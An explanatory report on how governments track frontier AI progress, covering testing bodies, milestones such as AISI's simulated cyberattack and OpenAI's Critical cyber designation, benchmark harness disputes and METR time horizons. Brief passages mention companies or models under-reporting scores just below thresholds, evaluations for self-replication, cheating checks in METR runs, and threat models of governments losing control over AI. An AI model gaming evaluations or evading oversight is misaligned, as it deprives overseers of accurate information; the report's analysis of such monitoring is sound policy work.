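# How governments track frontier AI progress and compare AI rules across countries

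## What governments try to find out about AI progress, and why

Governments monitor advanced artificial intelligence to notice changes while there is still time to act, much as they track inflation and infections. In the early 2020s, universities, non-profit groups and investors did most of the systematic tracking of AI. Since 2023, several governments have set up their own offices that test AI models and follow what other countries build and legislate.

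Governments want to know what AI developers at home can build, what those abroad can build, and what rules other governments apply to AI.

### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but no longer is. *Capability* means what a model can do when given suitable tools, instructions and computing budget, which may be much more than it usually does. For example, a model that normally answers a question about a software flaw with a paragraph of advice might find and exploit the flaw if given a command line and a day of computing time.

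A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, long served this purpose for image recognition. An *evaluation* is any organised attempt to find out what a model can do or tends to do. It may involve running benchmarks, or having specialists spend weeks trying to get the model to carry out a simulated cyberattack.

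*Training compute* is the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days of continuous use.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone, including a foreign government, can run and test it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way in June 2026, and the US government's testing centre has since assessed it. Outsiders have no such opportunity to examine *internal deployment*, in which a developer uses a model inside the company, often before releasing it or without ever releasing it. For example, a company's engineers may write code with a model that no customer can buy.

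### Three objects of monitoring

The US testing centre, housed in the standards agency NIST, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads evaluations of American and adversary AI systems and assesses the state of international competition. It also represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the US government tracks other countries' rules partly to resist them.

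A government has some leverage over its own developers because it can legislate or offer something in return for information, but it has much less over developers abroad. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, observed in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) that companies were developing many frontier capabilities outside the UK, while the information-gathering powers of the UK government and its regulators often don't extend abroad. Most countries are in this position or a weaker one, and foreign developers matter more to them than domestic ones.

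According to the same report, another reason to watch other countries is that a government that knows how far its rivals have actually got can avoid racing against an imagined lead. This seems right, but a government that learns a rival is close may well decide to speed up.

Foreign rules pose a different difficulty. Legislatures publish their laws, but someone still has to find the relevant provisions and classify them so that readers can compare them. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, does this by hand. Its entry for one provision of a US defence act, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), includes the full text, a summary, thematic tags, and a notice that a second editor has not yet checked the summary and tags.

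*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing this over time. For example, testing one model once is a measurement, and repeating a comparable test on each new model for two years is monitoring.

*Regulating* means imposing duties. In June 2026 the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that this part of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. As written, this part is therefore monitoring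 without regulation. A law that requires developers to report something does both, because it imposes a duty and produces monitoring data.

*Forecasting* means estimating what has not happened yet. It draws on monitoring data, and Whittlestone and Clark's own questions include what applications might be possible in two to five years. But officials can check a reported test score by running the test again, while to check a forecast they have to wait for events.

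### Who knows what

Developers learn about AI progress before anyone else and know the most about it, because they have to budget the computing power for a new model before training begins and they test the model during and after training. They then decide what to tell everyone else and when.

Companies have reasons to disclose little about their models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that these could be good reasons, since details help competitors copy a model and may help capabilities spread. But it objected that private companies then decide what to disclose, while governments have to make policy without the facts.

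In June 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone noted in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that as companies adopt more safety checks before release, more time may pass between the development of a capability and its announcement. During that time, a government that relies on public sources would not know about the capability, and the model may never be released. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased.

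Other parties hold pieces of the picture:

- The developer knows its training compute, its data, the results of its own evaluations and how its staff use the model.
- A chip seller knows how many chips it has shipped, of what kind and to which buyer, but generally not what the buyer trains on them.
- A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, knows which customer used how much of it and for how long. It may be able to infer that someone is training a large model, though not how good the model is.
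- An outside evaluator knows how the version it received performed on the tests it ran. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.
- An intelligence service may learn what foreign developers keep to themselves, but usually cannot publish its evidence.

Independent trackers work from the information that is still public. The non-profit Epoch maintains the best-known database of large models and fills gaps in the published details with estimates. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that such a database is retrospective, misses unreleased models, and becomes less complete as companies publish less.

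### Early proposals, 2021 to 2023

Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, a developer of AI models, made their proposal before this secrecy became the main worry. They wrote that technology kept surprising governments. Companies had spread facial recognition, deepfakes (convincing AI-edited video), biased language and vision systems and opaque recommendation algorithms before officials understood them. Governments that wanted information mostly convened experts, which the two thought too slow and too ad hoc. AI researchers were constantly producing usable data in benchmark scores, open papers and public datasets, but governments did not use it systematically.

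Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure two broad things. The first was the behaviour of systems already in use. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and also found large disparities. Both were periodic audits, but they wanted a continuous stream of such results because companies keep updating their products after an audit ends.

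Governments could also track new capabilities by counting research papers by field and country, following benchmark scores, and measuring inputs such as data, money and computing power. Inputs might give earlier warning than performance scores, because research on "scaling laws" had found a regular relation between the compute used to train a language model and how well it performs. Governments could compare trends as well. If scores on ImageNet rose faster than scores on deliberately harder variants of it, image recognition was becoming more capable faster than it was becoming reliable.

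The paper claimed six uses for all this. Governments could

- check whether deployed systems conform to regulation,
- publish rankings that reward better products,
- put impact assessments on a firmer footing,
- compare the strength of countries' AI research and industry,
- direct research funding,
- and get early warning of risks and opportunities.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments set the objectives and keep control of the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets and search tools. Universities and companies could do the specialised work under contract. In-house work would train public servants who understand the technology and reduce dependence on outside groups, some of which might not last. A likely failure, in their view, was that a government would create a measurement body whose output no policymaker needed. To avoid this, they recommended starting with small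 pilot projects, each answering a request from a particular part of government.

They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of oversight to deploy harmful products, policymakers would be caught by surprise and legislate in haste, and private money would fund measurement schemes that served commercial interests. Two years later, Mulani and Whittlestone described the policy response to ChatGPT's launch as hasty and panicked, which fits the second prediction. This is hardly independent confirmation, since Whittlestone helped write both texts.

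The proposal's largest gap for frontier models is a limit on government access, set out in a footnote. Governments would regularly analyse what is commercially available but would not seek privileged access to corporate information beyond what an ordinary customer could expect, although the main text allows that industry might share confidential information on security matters. This restriction mattered little in 2021, when leading developers still published most technical details. It leaves a government with almost nothing to examine when a company uses a model only internally.

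After the release of GPT-4, the Ada Lovelace Institute went further, with support from a UK government department. It adopted the 2021 definitions and listed five classes of things to measure: inputs, such as data and compute; facts about the model and its developer; the development process, including tests; direct outputs and outcomes, such as the number of users or accidents; and side effects, such as environmental damage. It was sceptical of benchmark scores as a guide to policy, because a system can score well if test questions were in its training data, and a score does not show how the developer achieved it.

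Its main argument was that governments can obtain information that no one else can. Companies may give a government commercially sensitive information that they would never give a university, and the government can compel them if they refuse. The institute suggested that developers submit standard reports, and that cloud providers share information on compute use and require documentation from customers who train models. Disclosure could be voluntary at first, and if needed, the law could later require it for systems above some threshold of compute or dangerous capability. To spare developers overlapping demands from many regulators, one central body would deal with the makers of *foundation models*, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models.

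The report recommended that the UK government start three pilots at once: a national record of harms and failures of AI systems, regular figures on compute use, and a request that developers give notice of large training runs. It described compute as a promising stand-in for risky capability, and as much easier to monitor than data or talent, but warned that more efficient training or new model designs could weaken the link between compute and capability.

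Mulani and Whittlestone had worked out a version of the third pilot in detail. They published it on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, as their own view and not the centre's, after interviews with researchers, UK officials and staff of leading AI companies. Developers would voluntarily send the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report" on each model above some level of compute or generality. The report would be updated as the work went on, from before training until after deployment, with a first version ideally at least a month before training and another a month before deployment. It would contain

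- the model's intended uses and its benchmark scores,
- every evaluation that the company had run, including those for cyberattack, weapon design and the ability of a model to spread copies of itself,
- the training compute and training time,
- and the number, type and location of the chips.

A policy manager and two technical experts would be enough to run the pilot.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had just promised the UK early access to their models, so the pair had to explain why access could not replace reports. A report could include results of tests that the government lacked the skill to run. It could state facts that nobody can learn by using a model, such as the amount of compute used. It could also arrive before training was finished, when there was no complete model to test.

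They saw two dangers. Reports might leak to competitors or criminals, so access to them would need strict limits. Companies that have to share bad results may also prefer not to look for them, so the government might need to promise restraint in how it used the information, and perhaps even offer some protection from liability. If the scheme is voluntary, the company with the most to hide can still stay out, whatever assurances the government gives.

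### The official bodies

The UK and the US built their new offices around testing access more than around reports on training runs. Five official bodies matter most for what follows.

- CAISI (now CAISSI), part of NIST in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers; ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.
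- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading models before and after release and informs British and allied policymakers.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- The US National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, has a part in the classified cyber benchmarking that the June 2026 order set up, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
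- The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress ordered in December 2025, brings together senior defence officials to study where advanced AI is heading, in the US and among its adversaries.

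## What counts as a milestone

The official bodies regularly produce test results, most of which require no action. Officials need a way to identify the few that do.

### Milestones, indicators and thresholds

A *milestone* is a dated event in which an AI system does a specified thing for the first time. An *indicator* is a quantity measured repeatedly to follow progress, such as a test score. A *threshold* is a value of an indicator, or a description of a capability, that triggers a duty or a decision when a model meets it.

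Analysts can turn an indicator into a milestone by picking a value and waiting for the first model to reach it. That value is also a threshold if a government has tied a duty to it. Analysts can also turn a milestone into an indicator by breaking the event into parts and counting how many each model completes.

In UK AISI's simulated cyberattack, The Last Ones, a model has to break into a mock corporate network and steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, including scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps fall into nine stages and that a model gets credit for each stage it reaches.

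AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a full multi-step attack in testing, which AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average number of steps completed is the indicator, and the first full completion is the milestone.

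The date of a milestone depends on details that are easy to leave out. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. If AISI had required success in at least half of all attempts, the first version would not have qualified. AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and scores were still rising at the cap. An exact definition of a milestone therefore includes the task, the tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the required success rate.

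### Four tests of a useful milestone

A milestone helps a government if it meets four conditions:

- Someone specified it before any model reached it. Otherwise whoever makes the announcement can choose a definition to fit the result.
- Someone outside the company can observe it.
- A decision depends on it.
- It comes early enough for that decision.

The Last Ones does well on specification because AISI fixed the steps in advance, and on observation because AISI ran the attempts itself. AISI could run them only because it had access to the model.

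The milestone is less useful for making decisions. AISI did not say what the British government would do once a model completed the test. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs, but this advice already applied before April. The step count did give some warning that a model might complete the test, since Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway.

AISI's simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The finding therefore applies only to small, weakly defended systems to which the attacker already has access, and AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended ones. The first version of the model could not finish AISI's other range, built around industrial control systems, but the later version soon completed both. AISI now plans ranges with active defences, because undefended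 ones will no longer separate the strongest models from each other.

### Milestones that OpenAI declared for itself

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the coming model GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cyber capability, the first model the company has put at that level. Under its rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

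OpenAI had written these conditions down before it judged Astra against them, so the designation passes on specification, though only loosely, because nobody has said how many systems count as "many". The evidence that OpenAI described was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI itself judged whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many" critical systems.

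Outsiders could observe little of this before release. They can confirm the two new flaws once the software's maintainers publish them, but they cannot check the designation as a whole.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability, so it allowed work on Astra only in more secure research environments. This is a sensible way to write a threshold, because the safeguards begin when the evidence becomes worrying, before there is proof. The designation followed 25 days later. On release, OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

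It's less clear how much the restriction slowed OpenAI down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, chip use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The rise offset about 85% of the drop. A threshold that applies to one model can leave the company's overall pace of work largely unchanged.

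OpenAI also set the threshold itself, in its Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) noted is an internal policy. The company then ran the tests, announced the result and chose the consequence, so a government that uses this milestone relies on OpenAI at every step.

*Research acceleration* also contains a weaker claim. On 6 September OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* traces this goal to October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set September 2026 as the target date.

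But the definition has no list of tasks, no success rate and no limit on human help. It refers to tasks of a few days, yet over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of only four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement, and the company tied no decision to the result. To its credit, OpenAI published the unflattering figure and argued that the law should require AI companies to track such progress in public.

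### Artificial general intelligence in US defence law

Congress has used artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a milestone without defining it. Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026 directs the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee to make policy for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. The definitions in the text that AGORA reproduces cover only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", and Lawfare confirms that the statute does not define AGI.

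An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". This definition would have helped only a little, because it specifies no tasks or test, and people could argue for years over whether a system has "potential".

The choice of definition matters a great deal to anyone trying to plan, because it can shift the forecast date for AGI by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers that covered two milestones people call AGI. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

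Section 1535 does not tie any action to someone reaching AGI. The committee must meet every three months and report by 31 January 2027, and it ceases to exist at the end of 2027. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign as of 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee by the April deadline. They noted that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due, depending on when it started.

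The committee could still propose a definition in that report, and Congress could put one in the next defence act. In mid-October, that act existed only as a version passed by the House and another from a Senate committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Meanwhile, President Trump has started calling artificial intelligence in general "Super intelligence", according to *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), so official use of that phrase no longer indicates any particular level of capability.

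### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and humans can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra and published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the day the model launched in September 2026.

Both results come from the same model and the same unpublished set of games, but they used different *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long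 conversations.

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had been arguing for its own settings since July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At launch, it presented its 99.9% score as maxing out the benchmark. Many outlets then compared that score with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake too. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large increase.

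Whether Astra passed a milestone depends on which one is meant:

- A system built on Astra solved practically the whole benchmark. This happened, and it matters to a government that wants to know what people could do with the model, because any developer can switch on the features that the adapter uses.
- Astra matched humans in efficiency. ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This also happened, but in the adapter.
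- Astra solved the benchmark in the Standard harness. It did not, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to.
- Astra is AGI. ARC Prize does not claim this, and had made clear when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would be no proof of it.

ARC Prize is better placed than OpenAI to announce such results, since it controls the unpublished games and has no model to sell. But it isn't completely detached. OpenAI's launch page quotes an ARC Prize staff member saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", with no mention of the harness. ARC Prize also committed to publishing both scores for every model only after this result. If it had said beforehand which harness and which score would count as solving ARC-AGI-3, there would have been much less to argue about. A government that plans to act on a benchmark should decide this in advance,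 probably by using the strongest available harness to judge what a model can do and a fixed one to follow the trend.

### Secret and public thresholds

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows why some people want to keep tests secret. Public questions leak into training data and let companies tune their models to the test. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They recommend that an independent body keep test sets private under strict access controls.

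Security officials also have a reason not to publish detailed thresholds for cyberattacks or weapons. Such a threshold would list the steps that experts consider hardest and most useful, which is close to a study plan for an attacker. The US government has classified its own threshold for cyber capability.

But if a threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials have applied it fairly, moved it under pressure or ignored a model that crossed it. Outsiders can also catch mistakes in published results. TNW could correct its comparison because ARC Prize had published the full table. The journalist Emily Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication. One was Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers with invented facts, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have a few percentage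 points of noise. That may well be true, but that much noise matters when a score is near a threshold.

Keeping the test questions secret and the rule public resolves much of the conflict. ARC Prize does roughly this, with unpublished games and open testing code. Congress chose something similar for the steering committee's report, which must be public but may have a classified annex. However, a company that knows the threshold and runs the test itself may still test its model half-heartedly and report a score just below it. The evaluator therefore needs to run the test, with enough time and computing budget to bring out what the model can do.

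### How much warning is enough

A delay between a signal and the response costs more when capability grows quickly. If a measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, it grows during the delay by a factor of

2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

With a doubling time of 4 months, a 6-month delay corresponds to growth by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The table shows other cases. It is an illustration, not a forecast, though both doubling times are within the range researchers have estimated for time horizons, the length of task a model can complete.

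| Delay between signal and action | Growth if the measure doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 1.15 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | about 70 times |

OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra to the designation. Eighteen months is a normal pace for legislation. Congress gave the Pentagon about 18 months to write a framework for assessing the AI models it uses, which Basumallik and colleagues thought might be too slow for the pace of AI progress. The draft SAFE AI Act also has an 18-month phase-in.

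Officials can use the same formula to decide where to put a threshold. Suppose they want a rule in force before models can complete a month of skilled work, about 160 hours, and the rule takes 18 months to prepare. They have to start when models can complete about 7 hours of work if the doubling time is 4 months, or a little over 2 hours if it is 89 days. Models will not look alarming at that point, which makes it hard to persuade anyone to act.

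The calculation assumes that growth stays steady throughout the delay. It also assumes that the signal arrives as soon as the capability exists, which is optimistic if a company uses a model internally for months before telling anyone. And it doesn't measure danger. A model that can handle tasks 23 times as long isn't 23 times as harmful, and it may become dangerous early in that growth or not at all.

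Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about advanced AI, has tried to identify the last moment at which a government could still act. In *The Closing Window*, published in August, Barnett (2026) argues that governments need to know before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe, or one that could automate AI research and so lead to such a model.

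He reasons that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but the finished model can run on a few. Its parameters fit into about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. Of the 15 developments that he thinks could take away governments' option to restrain AI, he rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of such a model.

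If Barnett is right, a milestone like "a model first does X" comes too late for the worst cases, because someone has to train the model before it can do X. Officials would have to judge from weaker models and training plans, but he concedes that nobody can tell before training what a system will be able to do. He also sees no clear points of no return, and no benchmarks good enough to support red lines. He therefore advises governments to act early rather than wait for clearer signals.

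This follows if the danger is as large as he thinks and early action imposes little burden. Some of his proposals seem fairly easy to adopt, such as mandatory reporting of capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Restricting the sale of AI chips to small buyers would be more burdensome, and a government that thinks the risk is lower could reasonably ask for more evidence first.

The RAND review, published in April, is more favorable to triggers. Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance which observable events would make them revise their plans. Their two examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and suggest following several indicators in real time.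 RAND discloses that language models did most of the drafting, with researchers directing and checking the work.

An outside body could test one of RAND's two triggers, the one about software projects, if it had access to the model and enough time. The other, about AI research, bears more directly on Barnett's deadline, but only the companies have the data to test it. Sarma and colleagues ask the companies to develop standard measures, but expect some to hold back for fear of competitors and regulators.

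## Measuring capability with tests

One of the triggers that Sarma and colleagues proposed for government action is a model completing several-week software projects. A government can act on this trigger only if somebody can tell how long a project a model can finish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published estimates of this since March 2025. Its measure is the *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR now also publishes time horizons for 80% success.

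A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks a model can do are, measured by how long they would take a person. The model itself usually finishes them several times faster.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear goal, so a program can score the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation derives a single number from these tasks.

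METR first times professionals, whom it pays to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or the time the task took during quality checks.

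These lengths are rough. Leaving out the people who failed probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But METR thinks its times are too long overall, because its contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does similar work every day.

METR then tests the model. Staff choose a harness and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. They run the model six times on each task in a larger set, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for cheating and check whether the model had a large enough budget. All this takes at least one to two weeks.

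The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of length counts as one equal step, whether from 10 to 20 minutes or from 4 to 8 hours. The curve has the form

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b × d)),

where P is the chance of success, d is the number of doublings from the 50% horizon to the length of the task, and b sets how steeply success falls. For a task exactly as long as the 50% horizon, d is zero and P is one half.

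Take Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. On METR's older set of tasks, its horizon was 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These lengths are log2(289 ÷ 27), or about 3.4, doublings apart. Success of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so b is 1.39 ÷ 3.4, or about 0.41. An 8-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, which gives a predicted success rate of about 43%. The same calculation works for other lengths:

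| Length of task for a skilled human | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of nearly five hours fails one in five half-hour tasks, but by this curve it still completes a third of tasks that would take a person two working days. The success rate that matters depends on the use. A company that wants to hand over routine work needs the 80% figure or something stricter. Lower success rates matter for attackers, because they can try repeatedly and need to succeed only once.

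A model's attempts at the same task are not independent. If they were, five tries at a 16-hour task would give Opus 4.5 an 87% chance of at least one success. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would mostly help with that last group.

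The curve is also unreliable far from the data. For Opus 4.5, it implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Even the 50% figure is uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.5 on the older tasks ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours). If the slope is held fixed, that range implies a predicted success rate between 30% and 64% on an 8-hour task.

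### How fast the horizon grows

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January METR (2026) released a second version of its estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time depends on the version and on the starting year:

| Models released | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks |
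|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the older estimates for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (range 129 to 211) | 131 days (range 107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Two officials could therefore correctly quote doubling times of six and a half months and three months from the same release. In the 18 months that a law might take, task lengths would grow about sevenfold at the slower rate, about a tenth as much as at the faster rate.

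The change from 165 to 131 days came mostly from the new set of tasks. With these tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, to 320 minutes. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones made the trend line steeper. METR believes the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. In March 2026 it also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

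In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) questions the shape of the curve. He recomputed the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

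Frontier models crossed most of this easy stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 60 minutes. Some of the growth measured over those two years may therefore have required less improvement than it seemed. By the same reasoning, models that keep doubling their horizons at the same pace beyond 30 minutes must be improving faster than before. Fithian's result also makes the 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 fragile, because a small change in success rate can move the 80% horizon a long way where difficulty barely changes with length.

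In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its next large update came on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities are "getting harder to measure".

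The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that the time horizon overstates how well models do on tasks for which nobody can write a scoring program in advance, such as choosing what to research next.

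The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a partial check on the trend. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so analysts can compare models over a longer period than any single benchmark allows. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the non-profit Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the index and three other measures. It found a clear acceleration in several of them, around the time in 2024 when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

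The index has since risen by about 15 points a year. Among the models METR has measured, each doubling of the 80% horizon has corresponded to a rise of about 5 points, so 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months. This agrees well with METR's recent figures but is weak confirmation, because the conversion rate comes from METR's own data. Epoch also warns that its measures lean towards programming and mathematics. Both subjects are natural targets for reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check, and progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

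### What the UK publishes

The most systematic official publication is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests the institute has run since November 2023. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report covers cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, and is meant to counter hype and misinformation. The first edition came out on 18 December 2025, and AISI had not published a second by late November 2026.

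In a May 2026 post, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. The pace had increased over time, and recent models had exceeded the institute's earlier trends. The institute also estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, so its figures and METR's suggest similar growth.

AISI describes its set of cyber tasks as narrow. Standard evaluations also cap the computing budget for each attempt, and AISI reported in July that raising the cap changed both how capable each model looked and how fast frontier AI appeared to improve. Newer models may make better use of a large budget than older ones. If so, a low cap hides more of the newer models' ability and makes progress look slower than it is.

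An annual report goes out of date quickly at this pace. If task lengths doubled every four months, they would have grown about sevenfold between the first edition and late November. Officials who rely on AISI for current figures need the posts, though these are harder to compare with one another than chapters of a single report.

### How tests go wrong

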